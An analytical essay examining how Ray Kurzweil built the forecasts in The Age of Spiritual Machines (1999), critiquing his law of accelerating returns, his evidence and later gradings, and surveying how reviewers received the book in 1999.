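# How Ray Kurzweil made the forecasts in The Age of Spiritual Machines (1999)

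## The book and its law of accelerating returns

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a book of technological forecasts by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He wrote it in 1998, and Viking published it in January 1999. Kurzweil was already known for a music synthesizer and for pattern-recognition technology, including a device that reads printed text aloud and software that transcribes speech. MIT named him Inventor of the Year in 1988. He had begun studying technology trends in the 1970s to help him time his inventions. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so an inventor has to design for the parts and markets that will exist when the product is ready.

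The book has three parts. "Probing the Past" covers evolution, intelligence and the mind. "Preparing the Present" covers building artificial brains and bodies and ends with a survey of computing in 1999. "To Face the Future" gives one chapter each to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2009, a $1,000 computer performs about a trillion calculations per second, and people conduct most routine business with simulated personalities. By 2019, $1,000 buys roughly the computing power of a human brain, and some people have automated companions, teachers and lovers. In 2029, $1,000 buys the power of a thousand brains. Machines claim to be conscious, and most people believe them. By 2099, no clear line separates humans from computers, and humans who exist as software far outnumber those who still think with neurons.

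Kurzweil tells readers they can go straight from the prologue to these chapters, but those who do will miss chapter 1, where he gives his reason for believing them.

### Why the forecasts needed a law

All four descriptions assume that computing power for a fixed price keeps growing exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it doubles every T years, after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T), so ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold. Kurzweil illustrates this with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the end, he owes 18 million trillion.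 Kurzweil counts about thirty-two doublings in the speed and capacity of computers since the 1940s, which puts 1999 at the middle of the board.

The best-known case of such growth is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the area of a transistor on a chip was halving every year. In 1975 he lengthened the interval. He said he had changed it to two years, but most others say eighteen months. Kurzweil thinks two years fits better. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so he estimates that every two years the same money buys twice as many components running at twice the speed.

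But transistors cannot shrink forever. Kurzweil expected their insulating layers to be a few atoms thick by about 2020, and Moore's law to end then. His forecasts for 2009 fall well before that date and those for 2019 just before it, but those for 2029 and 2099 fall after it. The thousandfold gain he forecast between 2019 and 2029 therefore has to come from some other technology.

Kurzweil did have some evidence that a successor to the chip would appear. On a chart of forty-nine machines, he had found exponential growth going back to about 1900, through mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. The chip was thus the fifth "paradigm", or type of hardware, to continue the trend. Still, four successions do not guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil himself mentions that Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, saw Moore's law as merely a set of industry expectations and goals.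 Kurzweil wanted a deeper cause, because if Isaac was right, the growth could end whenever the industry ran out of ways to meet its goals.

### The argument of chapter 1

He found it in what he calls the law of time and chaos. The argument runs like this:

1. In any process, the time between "salient events", those that change the process or strongly affect its future, depends on the amount of chaos. More chaos means longer gaps, more order means shorter ones.
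2. Evolution is not a closed system. It takes its variety from the disorder around it, and it builds on the order it has already created.
3. So order in an evolutionary process grows exponentially, and salient events come faster and faster. This is the law of accelerating returns.
4. Technology continues evolution by other means, with recorded knowledge in place of genes. So technology accelerates too.
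5. Computation is "the essence of order" in technology. So the power of computing grows exponentially.
6. When the chip reaches its limit, another computing technology will therefore take over.

Kurzweil gives the universe and the human body as examples of processes that slow down. The universe went through three major changes in its first billionth of a second, and later ones took billions of years. An embryo grows a body and a brain within a couple of months, while the milestones of adult life come years or decades apart. He argues that chaos increased in both cases.

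In Kurzweil's chronology, life and then technology developed at an increasing pace. The first organisms appeared about 3.4 billion years ago and multicellular plants and animals about 700 million years ago. Later steps in evolution took tens of millions of years, then millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged perhaps 500,000 years ago. Early humans needed tens of thousands of years to discover that a stone sharpened on both sides makes a better tool. The nineteenth century produced the railway network, the telegraph, photography and the telephone, and Kurzweil judged that the first two decades of the twentieth matched its progress.

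The law depends heavily on the meaning of "order", which Kurzweil defines as information that fits a purpose. The better the fit, the greater the order. For living things the purpose is survival, and for a program that evolves rules for trading shares it is making money. A simple design can therefore have more order than a complicated one if it does the job better. Kurzweil distinguishes order from both regularity and the amount of data. The sequence 01010101 is regular but conveys nothing new after the first couple of digits, and doubling the size of a phone book adds data without deepening its order.

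Kurzweil addresses the apparent conflict between his law of accelerating returns and the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in a closed system increases. He correctly points out that living things exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, and that their order is tiny compared with the disorder around them.

### Chaos, feedback and exponential growth

The law of time and chaos is the weakest part of Kurzweil's argument. Ian Hutchinson, a plasma physicist at MIT, complained in his *Essay Review* (2000) that Kurzweil uses "chaos" too vaguely, and in too many senses, for a reader to tell exactly what the law means. Kurzweil's own examples support the complaint. He counts a gain in order, with events speeding up, when evolution joins single cells into animals, but a gain in chaos, with events slowing down, when a fertilised egg grows into an animal, although both processes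 produce a body of many coordinated cells. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs greatly increased chaos, which should have slowed events down, but because mammals then flourished, he concludes that the crisis increased order. The law could be made to fit either outcome, so it did not predict the one that happened.

Others, including the critic Edward Rothstein, liked the idea better. In an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Rothstein said that if someone could formalize the idea, it was more startling than anything Kurzweil had written about computers, because it made the pace of change independent of any particular invention.

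The forecasts do not depend on why the universe slowed down, though, and one can keep the claim that technology builds on itself and drop the rest. Kurzweil moved partly in this direction in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which starts from positive feedback, in which the more capable methods of one stage create the next. The essay also makes the succession of paradigms part of the law and adds that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. By then Kurzweil was using the law to argue for a larger claim, that there will be a Singularity, a time of change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as treating the trend as proof that this will come. He still repeated the 1999 premises almost unchanged in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004).

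The book's premise that "evolution builds on its own increasing order" describes feedback, which can produce exponential growth but also slower or faster growth. Let x be the level of a technology. If x improves at a rate proportional to x, it grows exponentially. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the rate rises only with the square root of x, then x grows roughly as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If the rate rises with the square of x, then x becomes infinite at a finite date.

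In the 1999 book, Kurzweil supports the exponential case by remarking that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive", meaning that inventors try to improve things by multiples. This is a fair observation about engineering, since independent advances in chip design that each raise speed by 50 percent multiply one another's effect. But the remark does not address how often such advances arrive. If the wait between them grows, so does the doubling time.

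The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model that makes the assumption visible. Kurzweil writes V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so both quantities rise exponentially. The result was already in the assumptions. Had he let computing power rise with the square root of knowledge, the same model would have given computing power that rises in a straight line. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, on the ground that innovations multiply, but he does not test it against any separate measure of knowledge. He then adds spending on computers, which he takes to grow exponentially by itself, and obtains what he calls a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially.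 (His equations do lead to one. The formula he prints reduces to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.)

### Measuring order and counting milestones

Order also has no unit. We can't say that something doubles unless we can measure it, and nobody has a scale for comparing the order in a trilobite, a printing press and a Pentium. Kurzweil conceded part of this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he wrote that order is harder to measure than complexity and needs a measure of success made for each situation. For technology, he suggested economic success. But one can't draw a single curve through biology and technology if the measure changes from case to case. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who reviewed the book in *The Singularity Myth*, listed the lack of precise definitions and error estimates among its faults.

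Calculations per second per dollar have a unit, but they are an odd measure of order in Kurzweil's sense. He says that doubling the data in a phone book adds no order, and similarly, a computer that runs twice as fast does not necessarily fit its purpose any better. The evidence for the growth of computing per dollar is data on computers, and calling that growth "order" adds nothing to the evidence.

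That leaves the milestones as the main evidence for a general acceleration. One concern is that Kurzweil chose them himself, in hindsight. In 2005 he wrote that the acceleration does not depend on his selection, and he plotted fifteen lists of key events from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. In all of them, events became more frequent towards the present. He also reproduced twenty-eight "canonical milestones" that Modis had distilled from such lists.

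Modis is less confident in this data than Kurzweil is. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he admits that he added the dates to one of the timelines himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a biology professor had posted one online as a class assignment. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, provides a stronger case for Kurzweil. It reports that a list the Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up without knowing of Kurzweil's fits a very similar curve.

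So Kurzweil did not tailor the list. The deeper problem is that all these compilers look back from the same moment. People know more about recent events than about remote ones, and they divide recent events more finely. Modis's table has one entry for the first multicellular life but two for the half-century before 2000 (one for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and one for the Internet and the human genome). Modis raises this objection to his own work in an afterthought, where he says that fading memory alone would be enough to produce the exponential pattern. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook. Kevin Kelly makes a related argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his site The Technium, where he calls the approaching singularity an illusion that will always seem about to come true. More lists would not solve the problem, because their compilers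 share the bias. It would help to have a measure of importance that someone fixed before looking at the dates.

The milestones also raise a mathematical problem, because if each gap between them is a constant fraction of the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time. For example, gaps of ten years, five, two and a half and so on add up to twenty years. Modis's exponential fit to the milestones puts the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and change becomes infinite soon afterwards. Ordinary exponential growth never becomes infinite, and Kurzweil insisted in 2001 that the growth rates stay finite. The milestones and the computers therefore follow different curves, and the milestones are poor evidence for the trend in computers.

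Modis replaces the exponential with a curve that puts the next milestone around 2033. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that the milestones the exponential implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 did not appear. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone, and a historian of AI could easily nominate a candidate from those years.

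### Rabbits, S-curves and the end of growth

Kurzweil expected the objection that exponential growth always reaches a limit. His example is a species that enters a new habitat, like rabbits in Australia, and multiplies until it meets a predator or runs out of food. Such growth follows an S-curve, slow at first, then very rapid, then flat. He accepts that any single skill or technology follows this curve, and that Moore's law does too. But he argues that when one paradigm flattens, human innovation starts a new one. In his view, evolution as a whole needs only two resources, its own accumulated order and the chaos around it. Because he considers both "unbounded", he expects evolution to continue unless a catastrophe wipes out the entire process.

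Kurzweil was right that computing can advance beyond the limits of one kind of hardware, as it had after the vacuum tube, and he could name possible successors to existing chips: three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computers. These candidates support his forecast better than the law does. His account of resources is much less convincing, because computers also need factories, electricity and paying customers. In 2001 he softened "unbounded" to "relatively unbounded" and acknowledged that matter and energy set a limit, which he expected computing to reach only after the twenty-first century. He also discussed money, but only as something that speeds up growth, even though spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever.

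Hutchinson argued that the chess story usually shows that exponential growth exhausts its resources, since the emperor cannot pay, whereas Kurzweil used it to say that things get interesting from the middle of the board. Hutchinson thought Kurzweil had not explained how anyone would get round the limits of miniaturisation. He also disputed Kurzweil's record of past growth because it counted only digital machines. He estimated that the analog computers of the mid-twentieth century solved some equations about 100,000 times faster per dollar than Kurzweil's curve indicates for that period.

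Modis argued mathematically for a ceiling. The standard S-curve is X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly exponential. It doesn't differ from an exponential by 15 percent until growth reaches about 13 percent of M, so growth that looks exponential may have a ceiling only seven or eight times the present level. Kurzweil pictures successive paradigms as a chain of S-curves, but such a chain can itself be part of a larger S-curve that also flattens.

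This shows that past data cannot rule out a ceiling. They also can't show where a ceiling is, as Modis's own forecasts illustrate. He wrote in 2012 that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 percent of the population, would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, and would level off for the time being at 33 percent elsewhere. Use has since gone well past all three figures.

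Even if Kurzweil is right that technology accelerates without limit, his law can't be used to date anything, because it contains no doubling time. It also doesn't explain why the next technology should take over from the chip "without missing a beat", as he puts it. By his own account, evolution recovered from the death of the dinosaurs, and a delay of a million years is barely noticeable on that timescale. A delay of fifteen years between the chip and its successor would also be consistent with the law, and it would push the computer he forecast for 2029, with the capacity of a thousand brains, into the 2040s. Kurzweil instead got his dates by extending the past growth of computing per dollar until $1,000 would buy the speed of a brain.

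## How the dated chapters were filled in

Even if computing power grows on Kurzweil's schedule, a fast machine needs software to be useful, and nobody can work out from its speed how people will shop, study or find partners in 2019. Kurzweil calls the hardware necessary but not sufficient. He therefore needed an argument that fast machines would become capable, and then material for a few hundred statements about daily life.

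### From hardware to ability

In chapter 6, Kurzweil says an intelligent machine requires methods, knowledge and computation. He thought variations on a few simple methods would supply most of the methods needed. One is recursive search, in which a chess program tries each move, then each reply, then each reply to the reply. A neural net learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simulated neurons. An evolutionary algorithm starts from random solutions, keeps the best, alters them slightly and repeats the process for thousands of generations.

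Kurzweil admits in chapter 5 that knowledge was harder. Programmers had built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules one at a time. In a published study, one of these systems, MYCIN, matched or beat doctors at recommending treatment for meningitis. But writing the rules took a long time, experts could not explain most of what they knew, and the systems failed on cases nobody had foreseen. Kurzweil wanted machines to read and learn for themselves. He expected them to overtake people soon after matching them, because one machine could pass what it had learned to millions of others in a moment.

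Simulated neurons have to be organised to work as a brain, and Kurzweil proposes copying that organisation from human brains by reverse engineering. Researchers would freeze a recently dead brain, scan a very thin slice, scrape it away, scan the next one, and assemble the images into a model of the wiring. Better scanners would later map the brains of living people without harming them. Because the circuits within a region repeat, researchers would need to scan only part of each region. They would then work out how the region operates and build a faster version. Kurzweil distinguishes this from copying one person's brain connection by connection, which takes far more detail but less understanding. He uses reverse engineering to explain the machines of 2029 and the copying of individual brains to explain the people who exist as software in 2099.

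He had some evidence that this could work. Synaptics had made a chip that copied the early stages of mammalian vision, and other laboratories had built circuits that behaved like groups of up to several hundred neurons. He also pointed to the Human Genome Project, which began very slowly and then sped up. But scanning a brain is a less well-defined task than sequencing a genome, because researchers have to find out which features of the brain matter, while they already know that a genome is a sequence written in four letters. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but when Kurzweil was writing, nobody could yet derive the worm's behaviour from it.

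Kurzweil's own examples also suggest that speed and ability are only loosely connected. He reports that neural nets on a personal computer ran more than a billion times slower than a brain, yet came close to human ability at recognising print, speech and faces. So we can't predict when a computer will match a particular human skill just from when it will match the brain's speed. It could match the skill decades earlier or, if nobody finds the right method, much later.

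The timetable also has a gap. In the 2029 chapter, researchers have decoded fewer than half of the brain's specialised regions, but machines already seem to pass valid forms of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The rest of the machines' ability must come from something other than copied brain regions, presumably learning. Kurzweil was more right about learning than about scanning. The large language models of the 2020s got most of their knowledge from text, much as he had hoped, and nobody copied their wiring from a brain scan.

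### Products, trends and guesses

The chapters for 2009 and 2019 use the same ten headings, from "The Computer Itself" and "Education" to "Warfare" and "Philosophy". Kurzweil rarely explains where a statement comes from, but earlier chapters often show what he had in mind.

Many of the forecasts extend products that existed in the 1990s, including a good number of Kurzweil's own. He dictated much of the book at about a hundred words a minute using Voice Xpress Plus, a program from the speech company he had founded, and he predicted that people would create most text by dictation in 2009. His educational software displayed a scanned page and highlighted the words as it read them aloud. He predicted that young children would routinely use such software in 2009 and that future studies would show it improved their reading. He also expected his machine that read print to blind people to become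 a palm-sized device.

An inventor knows which products are nearly ready and can help make his own forecasts come true. Kurzweil did so with the palm-sized reader, which he developed with the National Federation of the Blind and released in 2006. His dictation forecast failed. By 2009 dictation software was good enough for many purposes, but most people still typed. The forecast had combined two claims, that the software would work well and that people would prefer it to typing, and trends in computing speed support only the first.

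In other statements, Kurzweil extends a social or economic trend into the future. He expected ten years of "continuous economic expansion" up to 2009, with the greatest gains in the stock market. In chapter 8 he notes that the value of American shares had more than tripled between 1989 and 1997, and links this to his law with a play on words: "The Law of Accelerating Returns includes financial returns." The United States went into recession in 2001 and again at the end of 2007, and the S&P 500 ended 2009 about a quarter lower than ten years earlier. When Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reviewed the forecasts for 2009 and found most of them wrong, The New Atlantis chose continued expansion as its favourite example.

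Kurzweil forecast that life expectancy would rise much faster than it had in the past. He writes that in North America and north-western Europe it had doubled from about thirty-seven years over two centuries. At that pace it would gain about four years by 2019, but he forecast that it would pass one hundred, a gain of more than twenty. He was relying on biologists to understand ageing by then, and the historical figures do little to support that assumption.

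He gives no basis for other statements. In 2009, the two most popular computer assistants are Maggie, who claims to be a waitress in Harvard Square, and Michelle, a stripper from New Orleans. In 2029, there are more lawyers than doctors, and the population has levelled off at around 12 billion. In the late 1990s, the United Nations projected a population of only about 9 billion in 2050.

Such statements become more common in the chapters set further in the future. The 2009 chapter has six numbered notes. The 2029 chapter has two, and in it Kurzweil jokes that there are "fewer references to look up" and no risk of embarrassment for decades. The 2099 chapter drops the headings. Its three notes are all attached to Molly's remarks about computing and engineering, and the page or so of description before them has none.

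Kurzweil writes the dated chapters in the present tense ("It is now 2009") and attaches no probabilities, so the disappearance of cables, which was easy to predict, sounds as certain as the arrival of reliable household robots by 2019. He is less sure elsewhere in the book. In chapter 6 he allows that he may be "off by a year or two" on computing power, and in the epilogue he gives a planet in Earth's position only a "better than even chance" of surviving its century of rapid computational growth. By his own estimate, then, there was a substantial chance that nothing like the world he describes for 2099 would ever exist, but a reader who turned straight to that chapter would not learn this.

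### The translating telephone

Kurzweil's forecast of a translating telephone went through all these stages. Such a telephone lets someone speak English while the person at the other end hears German. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in 1987 and 1988 and published in 1990, Kurzweil divided the problem into recognising continuous speech from any speaker, translating it, and producing speech in the other language. He expected each part to be good enough for a first system by the late 1990s, and telephones with "reasonable levels of performance" to follow early in the next decade. Knowledge (XXG)'s summary of the book gives his deadline as 2010.

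By 1998 all three parts ran on personal computers. Lernout & Hauspie, the Belgian company that had bought Kurzweil's speech business the year before, was preparing to demonstrate the whole system. From there, he forecast that people would "commonly" use translating telephones for many pairs of languages in 2009, and that the translation would be of high quality for most common pairs in 2019.

The forecast of a translating telephone is about as well founded as any in the dated chapters. Kurzweil had named its three parts in advance, he could check each one, and he knew the engineers. But the telephone could still fail even if each part worked, because each passes its errors to the next. If the recogniser gets 95 percent of words right and its errors are independent, only about 60 percent of ten-word sentences reach the translator intact. No curve could show the business risk either, and Lernout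 & Hauspie collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2000 and 2001. Kurzweil was right that a translating telephone could be built, but he expected it to be in common use too early. Google introduced an experimental conversation mode in January 2011, for English and Spanish only, and Samsung built live translation of calls into its phones in 2024.

### The record he offered as support

In chapter 8, just before the dated chapters, Kurzweil grades thirteen predictions from the late 1980s, most of them from the 1990 book. The impressive ones include a worldwide network linking almost all organisations and tens of millions of people, and a computer beating the world chess champion around 1998, which happened in 1997. He admits that one kind of speech recognition arrived several years late.

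Kurzweil introduces the list as the predictions that "worked out particularly well", so it can't give a success rate. He jokes that forecasters should need a licence, which they would get if at least half their long-range predictions had not turned out completely embarrassing. Readers can't apply that test to him using a list of his successes. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s summary, the 1990 book also predicted intelligent assistants by the mid-1990s, and that prediction is not among the thirteen.

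Some of his verdicts are generous as well. He had predicted that chips with more than a billion components would emerge around 2000, and in 1998 he wrote that this was "right on schedule". Laboratories had shown prototype memory chips of a billion bits in the mid-1990s. But Intel's Pentium 4 processor of November 2000 had 42 million transistors, and the company did not sell a processor with more than a billion until 2006. Whether the forecast was on time or six years too early depends on whether "chips" includes memory and "emerge" includes prototypes.

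He had also predicted that self-driving cars, guided by sensors in the road, would be technically ready by the end of the 1990s and feasible on major highways in the following decade. He counts this prediction as a success, citing successful tests in California in 1997 and a forecast by the National Automated Highway System consortium that such roads would open in the 2000s. The tests took place, but the US Department of Transportation withdrew its support from the consortium around the time Kurzweil was writing, and the roads never opened. He carried the prediction into the 2009 chapter, where drivers sit back and relax on "intelligent roads".

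### What Molly adds

From chapter 1 on, Kurzweil ends his chapters by talking to an invented reader. She has no name until chapter 7, when she introduces herself as Molly, a student who worries about her weight and a bump on her toe. In the dated chapters she grows older, and now he asks most of the questions and she tells him how things turned out. When she wonders how he can call her from 1999, he explains it as "poetic license".

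Sometimes Molly raises doubts that the main text leaves out. She tells Kurzweil in 2009 that the translating telephones are "constantly screwing up", although she still uses one to talk to her fiancé's father in Ieper, the Belgian town where Lernout & Hauspie had its headquarters. Her qualification is sensible and describes early speech translation more accurately than the chapter does, but it is easy to miss. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review, said that the telephone would be "perfected" within ten years. The qualification also makes the forecast hard to grade, because Kurzweil can point to the chapter if the telephones work and to Molly if they don't. When she says that virtual partners aren't popular, though he had predicted they would be, he replies that it may just be the circle she moves in.

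In the main text of the 2009 chapter, Kurzweil says only that bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll from cancer. In the dialogue that follows, Molly calls this an understatement, because drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil answers that he wasn't willing to predict that in 1998, after so many false hopes, though by writing the exchange he included the prediction in the book, with a note. The first widely used drug of this type, Avastin, reached the American market in 2004 and extended patients' lives by about five months in its main trial. Cancer still killed more than half a million Americans in 2009.

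By 2019 Molly has two children, and the dialogue describes things that are not in the main text. Parents must give their children a paste full of microscopic tracking devices. In October 2013, a former student in Oklahoma released a modified flu virus that killed sixteen thousand people, after which the government began rigorously enforcing its laws against private encryption. This is the most specific disaster in the four chapters, with a month, a place and a death toll. Kurzweil seriously expected that a graduate student would be able to make such a weapon, as he writes in the chapter itself, but he obviously did not mean that it would happen on that date. The story makes the danger easier to imagine, but it also suggests a detailed foresight that nothing supports.

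The 2029 dialogue works better. Kurzweil writes in the chapter that the definition of a human being has become a legal and political issue, and Molly's life shows what that would involve. She is helping to plan a census, and the commission can't decide whether to count virtual persons, since they can merge, split or produce thousands of personalities on request. She has left her husband for George, her computer assistant, and holds a patent on George's invention because he can't hold it himself. A virtual magistrate, officially the agent of a human judge, will hear the dispute over it. The dialogue raises practical problems that would follow if the forecast were true, and readers can consider them without believing the date, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely.

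The 2099 chapter is almost entirely dialogue. Molly interrupts Kurzweil mid-sentence and suggests that he continue with her observations because that will be easier. She has merged with George, can project a body whenever she likes, and has to keep at least three backup copies of her mind. Kurzweil asks whether she is really the woman whose brain was scanned, and she says that people settled this question at least twenty years ago. He then asks about a group that wants people to have the right to destroy all copies of themselves. If the authorities secretly kept a copy and revived it later, he asks, the original person would never know, so how can the copy be the same person? Molly says he wouldn't understand. Kurzweil deserves credit for raising a good question, but because Molly lives in 2099, he can have her say the problem is solved without solving it himself.

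### Later gradings

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his own forecasts for 2009. By his count, which King (2011) quoted in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics*, 115 of 147 were entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives another of his tallies, with 89 of 108 entirely correct, so even the number of predictions he counted varied. Stuart Armstrong, who had used the book as a case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), written with Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, asked volunteers to grade the forecasts instead. They found about half of the 2009 forecasts right and half wrong. For 2019, thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half came out strongly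 wrong. Part of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' comes from loose wording. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* could not work out what a statement about employees' learning meant. The decline in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 is harder to explain away, since volunteers judged both chapters. Such a decline would be expected if much of the 2009 chapter relied on Kurzweil's knowledge of products close to market, because that knowledge was much less useful for forecasting twenty years ahead than ten.

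## How reviewers judged the forecasts in 1999

Reviewers in 1999 could have checked Kurzweil's figures and reasoning, but the best-known reviews were mostly about consciousness. In *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, Talbott (1999) found it remarkable that one reviewer after another took the predictions seriously, often because of Kurzweil's earlier successes. He thought such a reception would have been unthinkable two or three decades before.

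Jon Katz, who reviewed the book for the technology site Slashdot, thought it deserved attention because Kurzweil's 1990 book had been right about the Internet and computer chess. In *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, Killheffer (1999) called Kurzweil's record remarkable compared with that of other futurists, although Kurzweil had picked the successes himself.

The philosopher John Searle was more suspicious. In The New York Review of Books of 8 April, he complained that Kurzweil used past successes to lend credit to much larger claims. Kurzweil had predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and he wanted readers to accept artificial brains within a few decades as the same sort of prediction. Searle was right to object, because chess programs had ratings that rose over the years and a forecaster could extend the trend to the champion's rating, but no such rating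 existed for artificial brains. Katz also warned that the earlier predictions were short-term and therefore safer.

### The computing curve

Several reviewers accepted the growth of computing with little scrutiny. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, Casti (1999) wrote in *Nature* that "all empirical evidence currently available" supported the law of accelerating returns. His example was that computers had taken ninety years to reach a million instructions per second and now gained another million every day. This makes sense only for computers of a fixed price, a condition he did not mention, because large computers had passed a million instructions per second in the 1960s.

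Katz made a bigger mistake, writing that $1,000 would buy the power of one brain in 2019 and of a thousand brains a year later. The book gives 2029 for the thousand. Killheffer was willing to bet that a $1,000 computer would match the brain within twenty years, because "simple math" supported it. By Kurzweil's measure, in which a brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, he would have lost. In 2019, a graphics card at about that price performed between ten trillion and a hundred trillion operations per second, depending on their precision, which is at least two hundred times too few.

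Searle granted the computing forecasts only for the sake of argument, since he considered them irrelevant to consciousness.

Damien Sullivan raised a more useful doubt after hearing Kurzweil speak at a San Francisco bookshop in January. Linksvayer (1999) described the talk on the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Kurzweil showed a graph of computing speed since 1900 that curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. He said that computers now doubled in power every year, and he talked about the computers of 2050. Sullivan, posting as phoenix (1999), calculated in *Re* that this implied about fifty more doublings, or a 10^15-fold increase in power for the same cost, compared with only a 4-billion-fold increase from the thirty-two doublings of the past century.

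Sullivan also wondered about the cost of chip factories, which rose with each generation. Nobody at the talk had asked about this. When someone asked about the physical limits of silicon, Kurzweil answered with three-dimensional chips and nanotechnology, but neither is a reason to expect cheaper factories. The objection applies most strongly to the chapter on 2099, but it also matters for 2029, which is thirty yearly doublings after 1999.

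None of these reviewers tested a number in the book against outside data in 1999. Hutchinson was the only reviewer who did, in December 2000. He pointed out that Kurzweil had left out analog machines and that speed per dollar had grown little within the mechanical, electromechanical and vacuum-tube eras. Most of the early growth came from the jumps between technologies. This makes the date of the next jump more important, but Kurzweil's law cannot be used to predict it.

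Nobody examined his figure for the brain either. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. A reviewer could have noticed from the book alone that this figure didn't fit his expected rate of progress. A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second in the 2009 chapter and matches the brain in the 2019 chapter, which makes it 20,000 times faster. That requires a doubling every eight or nine months, but Kurzweil expected one every year. The mismatch may be partly due to a change of unit, since the figure for the brain counts updates of connections between neurons, which specialised chips can perform more cheaply than general calculations.

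### From computing power to intelligence

Reviewers were more doubtful that fast computers would become intelligent ones. *Web links for "engineering everywhere"* (Khare, 1999), a mailing-list post, reproduces a *Slate* exchange in which the writer Jim Holt recalled AI's long history of failed forecasts. Before Watergate, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". This history was a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, but not to think that his methods would fail. Holt's partner in the exchange, David Bennahum, accused Kurzweil of believing that a chip becomes smart once its connections are as dense as a brain's. This was unfair, since Kurzweil wrote that hardware was not sufficient and proposed ways to supply what else was needed.

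In *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a dialogue printed in the Ottawa Citizen, the science-fiction writer Sawyer called the book brilliant but thought that Kurzweil vastly underestimated the difficulty of AI. The computer scientist Dewdney argued that nobody had made any real progress in imitating human intelligence since 1968, when Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a simulated world of toy blocks. But in the 1980s researchers had popularised backpropagation, a method of training neural nets with several layers, and the language models of the 2020s still learn that way. In Gary Chapman's Los Angeles Times column *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas, described the field better. He said AI had progressed a good deal in ten years, but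 the public did not notice because other kinds of programming had absorbed the results.

Someone at the bookshop asked Kurzweil a similar question, saying that people considered AI a failure. As Linksvayer remembered it, Kurzweil conceded that systems of hand-written rules had not lived up to the early claims and said, correctly, that neural nets that learn for themselves were the right approach.

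Chapman's column also included an economic objection from Rob Kling, who had organised a conference on these books at Indiana University. Kling asked who would build super-intelligent machines, given that companies wanted machines for specific, limited tasks. A factory needs a robotic arm, not a talking computer like HAL in *2001*. This fairly described the market in 1999, and a curve of computing per dollar doesn't show what people will buy. But Kling assumed demand would stay the same. Companies spent heavily on general-purpose language models in the 2020s, once they became useful.

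Killheffer accepted the hardware forecast but doubted that reverse engineering of the brain would keep pace with it. He suggested that understanding the brain might prove as hard as finding a single theory of physics. By his account, Kurzweil admitted only that he might have the details wrong, and that the first full AI might arrive in 2032 instead of 2029. If the brain is as hard to understand as Killheffer feared, the delay could be far longer than three years.

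Some of Katz's readers on Slashdot were more precise. One expected training a machine to take about as long as raising a child, because the machine would have to learn from people at human speed. If so, a machine that matched the brain's speed in 2020 would still need years of training. Language models later avoided most of this delay by learning from text that people had already written. Another reader asked why human musicians would routinely play with cybernetic ones in 2009 and not in 2008. This was a good question, since Kurzweil had no calculation that singled out 2009 and gave that date because he was writing a chapter about that year.

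Searle found an error in the book's mathematics. Kurzweil had presented the Church-Turing thesis as the claim that algorithms can solve every problem a human can solve. The actual thesis is that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution. Kurzweil's version would make human-level AI possible in principle, but the actual thesis leaves open whether human thinking is algorithmic. Sawyer agreed with the physicist Roger Penrose that some of it is not.

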